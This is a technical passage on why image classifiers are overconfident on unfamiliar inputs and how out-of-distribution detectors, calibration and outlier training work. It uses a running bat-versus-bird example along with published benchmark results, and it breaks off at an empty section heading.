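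For a network trained on ImageNet, confidence depended on how the algorithm built the images. When it changed pixels independently, which produces something like television static, the median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 rounds, though images for 45 of the 1,000 labels reached at least 99%. When it used formulas that produce regular patterns, the median was 88.1% after 5,000 rounds.

Many of the patterned images contained features of the label. The image labeled "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one labeled "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier only needs features that distinguish one label from the others, so it can assign a label to far more inputs than those that resemble its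 training examples.

Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with the images that had fooled them as an additional class. On ImageNet, this reduced median confidence on new patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the digit network could still be fooled after 15 rounds of retraining. These experiments show that a search can find such images, but not how often a network would receive one by chance. Pearce and colleagues later ran a digit network on about 100 million random black-and-white images, and the ones it classified with the highest confidence all contained traces of digits.

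### Calibration on familiar data

A developer might hope to correct excessive confidence after training. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, while that of an older five-layer design matched its accuracy closely. The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before softmax:

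p(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zₗ / T)

Here zₖ is the score of label k, and the sum runs over all labels l. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

Suppose a classifier states 99.9% confidence on held-back animals but labels only 96.9% of them correctly. A temperature of 2 corrects this by halving a sparrow's logit from 6.9 to 3.45, which lowers its probability of being a bird to 96.9%. The same temperature lowers the bat's probability from 99.6% to 94.1%, so the classifier still labels the bat a bird, with nearly as much confidence as it has for a sparrow. With two labels, dividing the logits by a temperature never changes how inputs rank by confidence, so it can't make a bat easier to distinguish from the birds. A temperature of about 13.6 would lower the bat's probability to 60%,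 but it would also lower a sparrow's to 62%.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes a predicted label. They also describe how the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero if the classifier labels every held-back example correctly. A developer who calibrated the bat classifier on new sparrows, gulls, dogs and cows could therefore get a T below 1. At T = 0.5, the classifier's probability that the bat is a bird rises to 99.998%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above to prevent this.

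Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well calibration holds up when inputs change. They calibrated networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Temperature scaling kept confidence close to accuracy under mild distortion, but the gap grew considerably under stronger distortion. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction on these pictures.

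Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling on the task of predicting whether a user would click on an advertisement. They simulated change by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. On the changed data, the temperature fitted to the original data made the probabilities less accurate than no correction. Calibrating a classifier on familiar data can improve, barely change or worsen its probabilities on other data, and the calibration examples are not enough to predict which will happen.

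### When confidence falls

Softmax confidence gives some indication of whether an input is familiar. If it gave none, a detector based on it would have an AUROC of 0.5, but Pearce and colleagues report values from 0.75 to 0.99 for various datasets and networks. Methods designed to do better typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Many researchers have nonetheless concluded that confidence gives no indication of familiarity. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements to this effect from papers published between 2016 and 2024, including the one by Hein and colleagues.

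Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a broader pattern. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards a single constant answer. This was close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input, which they call the optimal constant solution:

f\* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

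For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training data. With equal numbers of birds and mammals, that guess is 50% for each. With the 20 birds and 41 mammals in the Zoo file, it is 33% for "bird" and 67% for "mammal".

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets of pictures and text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant guess. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the predictions tended to be to that guess. For one text dataset, they kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network had classified wrongly. Wrong answers usually have lower confidence, so this selection may exaggerate the effect in that dataset.

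Each layer of a network multiplies the values it receives by weights and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, and the biases in the last layers largely determine the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would return if the signal in a late layer were zero, the result was close to the best guess that could be made without seeing the input.

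They also proved parts of this for a simplified ReLU network. In that proof, the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias approximates the best constant guess if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

Weak signals would make any classifier's probabilities more equal, so the classification results alone don't show that outputs move toward the best constant guess in particular. Kang and colleagues therefore also tested networks that predict a number and a margin of error. On unfamiliar inputs, the predicted margin grew, as it would if outputs were moving toward the best constant guess. If all outputs had simply shrunk, the margin would have shrunk too.

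The constant guess that a network reverts to depends on what its developer trained it to predict. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action: 1 for choosing the correct label out of ten, −4 for choosing a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. The average reward for any particular label is (1 − 9 × 4) / 10 = −3.5, so the best constant guess gives declining the highest reward. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier cannot decline, so it still returns a label even when its probabilities drift towards the constant guess.

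The datasets included LIVING-17 and another BREEDS test, so the drift also occurs for unseen subgroups like the bat. But average confidence on unseen LIVING-17 animals was 84%, so the drift can be far too small to prevent confident errors.

### Strong features and familiar combinations

The theorem and the drift towards a constant are compatible, because they concern inputs with opposite effects on the network's features. Pearce and colleagues write the score of a label as a product:

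score of label k = |z| · |wₖ| · cos θₖ

Here z is the vector of last-layer features, |z| is its length, and wₖ is the weight vector for label k. The angle θₖ between z and wₖ measures how well the combination of features matches the label, and its cosine is 1 for a perfect match. Multiplying |z| by a number has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that number for this input only.

In the two-feature bat classifier, the bird logit is 6.9 × strength × match, if strength is the length of the feature list relative to a sparrow's. The bat's features are as strong as the sparrow's, and the match is 0.8:

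| Input | Strength | Match with "bird" | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Bat | 1 | 0.8 | 99.6% |
| Bat with features a tenth as strong | 0.1 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Bat with features ten times as strong | 10 | 0.8 | over 99.99% |

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers inputs whose activation of the learned features grows without limit, while Kang and colleagues observed inputs whose activation weakens. The ordinary bat activates those features as strongly as a sparrow does and in nearly the same combination, so neither result covers it.

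*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which classifiers tend to confuse new categories with very similar familiar ones and are highly confident when they do. In Hein and colleagues' measurements, the network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 82% on handwritten letters but only 49% on grey photographs. Letters consist of the same kinds of stroke as digits, so they probably activate more of the network's features than photographs do.

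How strange an input looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how strongly it activates those features. The CIFAR-10 network was more confident on smoothed noise than on any of the unfamiliar sets of real pictures. Kang and colleagues found a similar exception in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant guess, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Inputs altered deliberately to cause errors also produced stronger features.

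A familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one in the same picture. Dietterich and Guyer point out that the familiar object activates all its usual features and keeps the top score high. A photograph of a sparrow next to a bat could get a confident and partly correct "bird", with no sign that it also shows an animal the classifier was never trained on. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately if unfamiliar objects are likely to appear alongside familiar ones.

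## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The two-feature classifier gives the bat a 99.6% probability of being a bird, slightly less than the 99.9% it gives a sparrow. A detector tries to exploit differences like this one. It computes a score S(x) for each input x, with higher scores for more familiar inputs, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

accept x if S(x) ≥ τ, and refuse it otherwise.

To set the threshold, a developer scores ordinary examples held back from training and picks a value that most of them exceed. This step needs no OOD examples. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, follow the convention of accepting 95% of ordinary inputs, which means the detector will reject one in twenty.

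The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that get past this threshold. A "positive" here is an input that the detector accepts as ordinary. Lower values are better, and a detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%. Because FPR95 describes only one threshold, two detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but very different false-positive rates.

### Four scores

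The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = maxₖ p(k)

Using a classifier's own confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs needs almost no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that confidence can rank inputs usefully even when its values are misleading. A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but the AUROC was still 0.90 because most real digits got even higher confidence. The method did worse on inputs close to the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described this baseline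 as hard to beat.

The energy score uses the raw scores zₖ before softmax turns them into probabilities:

S(x) = ln Σ exp(zₖ)

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a classifier's label scores, and it takes almost no extra computation. Its negative is called the energy, which should be low for familiar inputs. A picture of a gull with label scores of 3 and 1 has an energy score of 3.1. Lowering both label scores by ten doesn't change the confidence, but it reduces the energy score to −6.9, so the energy score can reflect evidence against every label. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Its confidence was 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

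Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs because it raises the score of the right label, which dominates the sum. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, since a network could lower all its scores for gulls by ten without increasing its loss.

A third score measures how far an input's last-layer features, h, are from those of the nearest class:

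S(x) = −min꜀ (h − μ꜀)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

μ꜀ is the average feature vector of class c, and V is a matrix that describes how features vary within a class. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where training examples of the same class vary little. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, with the same shape for every class. The developer has to run the training data through the network once to estimate the averages and V. The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) requires more computation because it also shifts each input slightly towards its nearest class before measuring the distance, and combines the results from several layers.

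A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It measures the distance to the n-th closest training example, whose features are h₍ₙ₎:

S(x) = −‖h − h₍ₙ₎‖

A nearest-neighbour detector has to store the features of the training examples and search them for every new input. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) timed many detectors on ImageNet and found that the nearest-neighbour method was slow both to set up and to run.

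### The bat and the faint bird

Suppose fog makes a real bird hard to see and halves the strength of both its features, so they are (1.5, 0.5) instead of the sparrow's (3, 1). The table compares this bird with the bat after about 1,000 steps of training, when the multiplier c in the weights c(3, 1) is 0.69. The energy score uses separate bird and mammal scores, which are equal and opposite because the weights start at zero.

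| Input | Logit | Confidence | Energy score | Distance from sparrow, by logit | Distance from sparrow, by raw features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow (3, 1) | 10c | 99.9% | 3.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Bat (3, −1) | 8c | 99.6% | 2.77 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Faint bird (1.5, 0.5) | 5c | 96.9% | 1.76 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

A confidence threshold high enough to reject the bat also rejects the faint bird, which the classifier labels correctly. The energy score ranks the three animals in the same order as confidence does, and so does distance if the detector measures it on the logit. No other formula based on the logit can solve the problem, because a slightly faint bird at (2.4, 0.8) has exactly the same logit as the bat, 8c.

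The raw features contain the missing information. All the training animals lie on a straight line through (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and so does the faint bird, but the bat is 1.9 units away from that line. Suppose birds vary around (3, 1) with a typical spread of 1 along the line and 0.2 across it. The faint bird's Mahalanobis distance from the average bird is then 1.6, and the bat's is 9.5. Adding more faint birds to the training set would also improve a nearest-neighbour detector, because the faint bird would be closer to its nearest neighbour, but no animal on the line can be closer to the bat than 1.9.

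Measuring how unusual a photograph is from its raw pixels has proved difficult. In *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) recalls that in 2016, deep learning models that estimated an input's probability detected anomalies little better than chance. Most detectors therefore use the network's last-layer features. These contain more information than the logit, but only what the network learned for its original task. This is one reason Li and colleagues argue that such detectors answer the wrong question.

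The detector could also separate the two animals by ignoring how strong their features are. If it rescales every input's features to the same length as the sparrow's before calculating confidence, the faint bird becomes identical to the sparrow and gets 99.9%, while the bat stays at 99.6%. A threshold between the two would then work, but a nearly blank input at (0.03, 0.01) would also become identical to the sparrow and get 99.9%.

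Park and colleagues found both effects in real networks. On CIFAR-10, removing the length of the features improved the FPR95 of the confidence score from 37% to 28%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it worsened the AUROC of the energy score from 0.88 to 0.65. They suggest that the length of the features contains useful information on more varied data. Their own method divides the features by a power of their length instead of the full length, with a small power for ImageNet and a larger one for CIFAR-10.

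### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Instead of only scoring a finished classifier, a developer can train it to be uncertain about a sample of strange inputs. The best-known method is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks developed with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

average of −ln p(y) over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ ln p(k) over outliers

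Here y is the right label, K is the number of labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is lowest when the classifier gives every label the same probability. Hendrycks writes that the effect extends to new kinds of input. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs trained with rhinos and telephones as outliers would also be less confident about aeroplanes and emojis.

In the two-feature example, the effect depends heavily on the choice of outliers. An aeroplane flies but has neither feathers nor fur, so its features are (3, 0), and its logit is three times the weight on flight. The penalty pushes that weight towards zero, so the classifier separates birds from mammals by their coat instead. Training the classifier only to be uncertain about outliers can therefore also correct a wrong rule. With λ = 1, by the time the classifier is 99.9% confident about sparrows, it is also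 99.9% confident that the bat is a mammal.

Fur hats would be a bad choice of outlier because they don't fly and they have fur, the same features as cows. With λ = 1 and only fur hats as outliers, the total loss is lowest when the classifier is 75% confident on both cows and sparrows, and it still assigns the bat a 71% probability of being a bird.

Random noise works well here. If each outlier has a random flight value between −3 and 3 and a random coat value between −1 and 1, flight and coat end up with equal influence. They cancel exactly for the bat, which gets 50%, while sparrows get about 92%. This works because noise with two features covers every combination, including flight with fur, but random pixels will almost never form a picture of a furry animal with wings.

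Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested an equivalent loss and showed how much the choice of outliers matters for pictures. They trained one network to read house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. At the 95% threshold, it detected 100% of the pictures in two other photograph collections, up from less than half. They then trained a network on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. Its detection of house numbers rose from 14% to 99.8%, but its detection of pictures from the other two collections fell from about 14% to about 10%.

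A large and varied set of outliers can work much better. Liu and colleagues used tiny pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in the CIFAR collections. Outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51% to 8.5% across six test sets. Their own variant, which penalises familiar pictures whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another, reached 3.3%. The method relies on later strange inputs sharing features with the collected outliers. They probably did in these test sets, which contained house numbers, textures and ordinary scenes, but a developer can't check this for a kind of input nobody has thought of.

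Hein and colleagues avoided collecting outliers by using smoothed random noise. Training on noise alone left a gap, because small changes to a noise picture could still produce high confidence. Their adversarial version, ACET, therefore looks for the worst case near each noise picture v:

average of −ln p(y) + λ · average over v of max ln p(k), for any label k and any picture u within ε of v

The probability p(k) is the classifier's answer for u. At each training step, a search of 40 steps changes the pixels of v by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find a picture with high confidence. The classifier then learns to lower its confidence on that picture. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the minimum is 10%:

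| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ACET did not increase the error rate on CIFAR-10, but it also did not reduce confidence on unfamiliar photographs. It relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs resemble noise more than they resemble the training pictures, which is not true of a photograph of a bat.

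Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, generate outliers that are much closer to the training pictures. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. The method has four steps:

1. A network compresses each training picture into a short list of numbers, called its code, and learns to turn codes back into pictures.
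2. The method divides the space of codes into one cell for each training picture. A point t belongs to the cell of the code yᵢ with the largest value of yᵢ · t + hᵢ. An algorithm adjusts the constants hᵢ until every cell contains an equal share of random points.
3. For each pair of neighbouring cells, it measures the angle between their codes, and keeps the 10% of boundaries with the largest angles. Two pictures on either side of such a boundary are neighbours in the division but have very different codes.
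4. It blends the codes of each such pair and turns the result into a picture. During training, these pictures make up half of each batch, and the classifier learns to give them equal probabilities for all labels.

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence from 84% to 13% on house numbers and from 86% to 65% on CIFAR-100 photographs. Outlier exposure reduced it only to 56% and 81%, respectively. But the error rate on familiar pictures rose from 5.8% to 7.5%.

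The gains on ImageNet were small. FPR95 fell from 53% to 49% on pictures of plants and animals and from 67% to 64% on a varied collection of photographs, and it hardly changed on textures. On familiar pictures, the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.4%, while average confidence rose from 80% to 89%. These averages suggest that the network became more overconfident on familiar pictures, although Tang and colleagues report only a small change in calibration.

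The method relies on strange inputs resembling blends of training pictures. In the two-feature example, every blend of a sparrow and a cow lies on the line between them. The faint bird is three parts sparrow to one part cow, so the method would lower confidence in it. The bat is off the line, so its logit would stay at four fifths of the sparrow's. Blending the codes of photographs might produce new combinations such as wings with fur, but the method has no step to search for them.

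### Benchmark results in 2026

Park and colleagues compared many detectors on the OpenOOD tests. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over two near-OOD and three far-OOD collections. The near-OOD pictures come from classes similar to those in ImageNet and from a hand-picked set of difficult objects. The far-OOD pictures show plants and animals, surface textures, and many other subjects.

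| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 66% | 51% |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 69% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 | 85% | 63% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% | 34% |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 63% | 19% |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.79 | 0.94 | 63% | 25% |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values. ASH removes the weaker last-layer features and simplifies the rest before scoring. FOLD, Park and colleagues' method, measures how sharply the energy score curves as the last-layer features change. With two labels, this curvature is largest where the classifier is least certain.

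Detectors have become considerably better at catching far-OOD pictures since 2016, but have barely improved on near-OOD ones. The original confidence score let 66% of near-OOD pictures through, and the best detector in the comparison let through 63%. Hassan and colleagues report a similar contrast for their method, which multiplies a score by a measure of how strongly each of the network's filters responded. It reduced FPR95 to 17% on four ImageNet test sets, compared with 65% for plain confidence, but was only marginally better than an earlier method at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

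Results are better on the small CIFAR-10 images. The nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 34% for near OOD and 24% for far OOD, compared with 48% and 32% for plain confidence.

OpenOOD sorts its ImageNet test collections into near and far by how hard they are to detect, because ImageNet has too many kinds of picture for a clear division by subject. The gap between near and far is therefore partly a result of how the groups were defined. The table shows how much difficulty varies, but it is weak evidence that resemblance to the training data causes the variation.

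The ranking of detectors also changes from one network to another, so a developer can't simply adopt the winner of a published comparison. ASH did best on average with the ImageNet ResNet-50 but worst on CIFAR-10 and with RegNet, another network trained on ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.67 with ResNet-50 and 0.88 with RegNet. In Park and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, energy had a higher FPR95 than plain confidence, 48% against 37%. Hassan and colleagues found the reverse, 36% against 58%, with the same network design but separately trained networks and partly different test sets.

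Hassan and colleagues object that OpenOOD leaves out several difficult test sets and lets developers tune their detectors on a sample of OOD pictures. Park and colleagues' results support the objection about tuning. When they tuned FOLD with ReAct using only familiar pictures, its average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 0.88 to 0.84. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect should probably rely on the lower figure.

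### What the rates mean in use

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common strange inputs are, but a detector's usefulness does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures and 1% of them are strange. The table applies ASH's ImageNet results at the usual threshold:

| | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Strange pictures refused, out of 100 | 37 | 81 |
| Ordinary pictures refused, out of 9,900 | 495 | 495 |
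| Share of refused pictures that are strange | 7% | 14% |
| Share of accepted pictures that are strange | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A person who checks the refused near-OOD pictures would look at about 14 for every strange one. Strange pictures would still make up 0.7% of those that reach the classifier, compared with 1% without a detector. If only one picture in a thousand is strange, fewer than 1 in 100 of the refused pictures would be strange for near OOD. At that rate, even a detector that caught every strange picture would refuse about 50 ordinary ones for each strange one, because the threshold fixes the share of ordinary pictures that the detector refuses.

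Hendrycks and Gimpel anticipated this problem and also reported a measure that accounts for how common unfamiliar inputs are. It is roughly the share of refusals that are justified, averaged over different thresholds. In a test of a news story classifier where 4.5% of the stories were on unfamiliar topics, the AUROC was 0.92, but this measure was only 0.56.

Refusing ordinary inputs can prevent errors if the score is confidence, because the refused inputs are the ones the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. But some refusals, like that of the faint bird, discard a correct answer.

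A developer who can't check 500 pictures could accept 99% of ordinary pictures instead of 95%, which would cut the number of ordinary pictures refused from 495 to 99. More strange pictures would then get through. FPR95 doesn't show how many more, so the developer would have to measure that with strange pictures of the kind the system will receive.

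## What detectors miss and why

Detectors have improved much less on images that resemble the training data than on images that look very different from it. Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not close this gap, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Feature-based detectors, such as those using Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Detectors based on confidence or energy measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. An input from outside the training distribution can still have ordinary features and a confident label.

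### Features that fail to separate

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of new pictures correctly. Cats differ from aeroplanes and trucks in so many ways that the network never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features it produced for pictures of dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

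A network trained on ImageNet's thousand labels has to make finer distinctions, so its features might contain enough information to reveal a foreign picture. Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the network's features for both familiar and foreign pictures, an advantage no real detector has, and then trying it on new pictures of both kinds. Even this "oracle" could not clearly separate the two on the harder collections, for any of four networks. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as unavoidable for every feature-based detector, which is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some pictures that a linear classifier can't.

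Detectors also do worse than the oracle because most features don't help distinguish familiar pictures from foreign ones. Li and colleagues pooled the two kinds of pictures, found the combinations of features that varied most, and kept only as many as gave the best results. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average.

The two-feature example shows how irrelevant features make detection harder. The bat's Mahalanobis distance from the average bird is 9.5, so its squared distance is about 90, while few birds have a squared distance above 10. Suppose the network also computes 2,000 features that vary among bats just as they do among birds. Together they add about 2,000 to every animal's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 63. The bat's extra 90 is now hard to distinguish from this random variation, and the AUROC falls from nearly 1 to about 0.84.

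A developer can't simply discard the irrelevant features, because which features are irrelevant depends on the foreign input. In one network, the 32 feature combinations that best revealed new kinds of object made the detector worse at catching surface textures and pictures of plants and animals.

### Uncertain labels and foreign inputs

An ordinary photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, and a classifier with a label for each may be unsure which to choose. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet pictures that have several valid labels with pictures of foreign objects. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

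The bat example shows the opposite error. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of striped surfaces as about familiar objects. Across 14 networks and three collections of foreign pictures, the confidence score failed to flag an average of 66.5% of the foreign pictures at the usual threshold.

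Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model was right 96% of the time on familiar text. A detector using its confidence score accepted 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. But those pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so they are an unseen subgroup, like the bat, and accepting them is a mistake only when the model's answer is wrong.

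### Detectors inherit the classifier's bias

Which out-of-distribution inputs a detector misses can depend on which features the classifier learned to use. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, named this effect after a psychology experiment. Participants counted the passes made by a basketball team dressed in white, and many never saw a person in a gorilla costume cross the court.

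Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained these objects. They annotated 11,355 images across three public datasets by the colour of the unfamiliar object. Most detectors were better at catching red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than green, purple or black ink. For a nearest-neighbour detector, the AUROC was 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the other colours. Feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 points when the object's colour differed from the lesion's, while confidence-based detectors lost 1.5.

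Photographs with red ink might differ from the others in more than colour, so the researchers made copies in which only the colour of the chart changed. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.86. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion did not raise the AUROC, so for this detector the copies support an effect of colour in only one direction.

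An experiment with chest X-rays is better evidence that the classifier's training matters. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score was better at detecting bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the score became better at detecting dark squares.

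Differences in colour may lie mostly along directions in which the network's features already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to such directions, so a large change in colour would hardly affect the score. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar objects.

The classifier's bias can't explain the whole effect, because some detectors that never use the classifier showed similar drops. This suggests that properties of the images also play a part. The missed objects also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black ink.

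### Four common remedies

Li and colleagues tested several methods for improving detection, including outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about a sample of strange pictures. For a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in pictures that were distorted or came from other collections. In the two-feature example, using aeroplanes as outliers happened to correct the classifier's rule, but Li and colleagues' experiment shows that training for uncertainty can also make a classifier less accurate.

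Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, because they are more like porcupines.

Some methods compare predictions from many plausible sets of weights and treat disagreement as a sign that an input is from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues argue that more training data leaves fewer plausible sets, so disagreement shrinks even for inputs that are just as far outside the distribution. When they tested an approximate version of such a method on pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training pictures made its detection worse, closer to that of a single network.

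The objection doesn't always hold. In the two-feature example, classifiers that fit the training data perfectly could still give the bat different logits, no matter how many more sparrows and cows were added.

Larger networks and more training data help. With a ResNet-50, the confidence score missed 77% of the foreign objects in a difficult collection. With the largest network in the study, trained on a huge collection of internet pictures, it missed 56%, and the best of the four scores tested missed 45%. But even the oracle had an error of more than 5% with this network, and the ordinary detectors still did much worse than the oracle.

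Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the system should detect a change in its inputs or cope with it. A medical classifier that receives scans from a new hospital should usually still give the right diagnosis, so training it to be uncertain about unfamiliar scans could be counterproductive. They consider training on many classes useful but not sufficient for detecting new ones. They recommend an "anything else" label only if the developer can collect examples that represent what the system will encounter.

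### Estimating how likely a picture is

A detector could also work without the classifier. It would use a generative model to estimate each picture's probability density under the training distribution, and refuse pictures with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail badly.

Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new photographs of the kind it was trained on, although it had never seen house numbers. Density was measured in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value with the model, so a lower number means a higher density. The average was 3.39 for the training photographs, 3.46 for new photographs and 2.39 for house numbers. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the difference between new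 photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits, which means that a typical house number got a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical new photograph.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other kinds of generative model, and in models trained on other pictures. A model trained on clothing rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. The effect didn't run both ways, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. They analysed a simplified model and attributed the effect partly to how much the pixel values vary in each collection. A bell curve, for instance, is highest at its centre, so foreign values that all lie close to the centre get a higher density than most of the values the curve was fitted to.

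A perfect density model would not solve the problem either, as Li and colleagues point out. Whether an input x is more likely to be foreign than familiar depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of the training distribution estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs are numbers from an equally wide curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats −2 and 2 as equally strange, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its centre far below zero, simply rates lower numbers as more familiar, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible.

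Density also depends on details that may not matter for the task. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that learns how common each breed is would assign any particular dog about a hundredth of the density it assigns any particular cat. This difference doesn't help a developer who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

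Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Any such method has to make an assumption about foreign inputs, because the ratio includes p(x | foreign) and the training data contain no information about it.

### Which assumptions are enough

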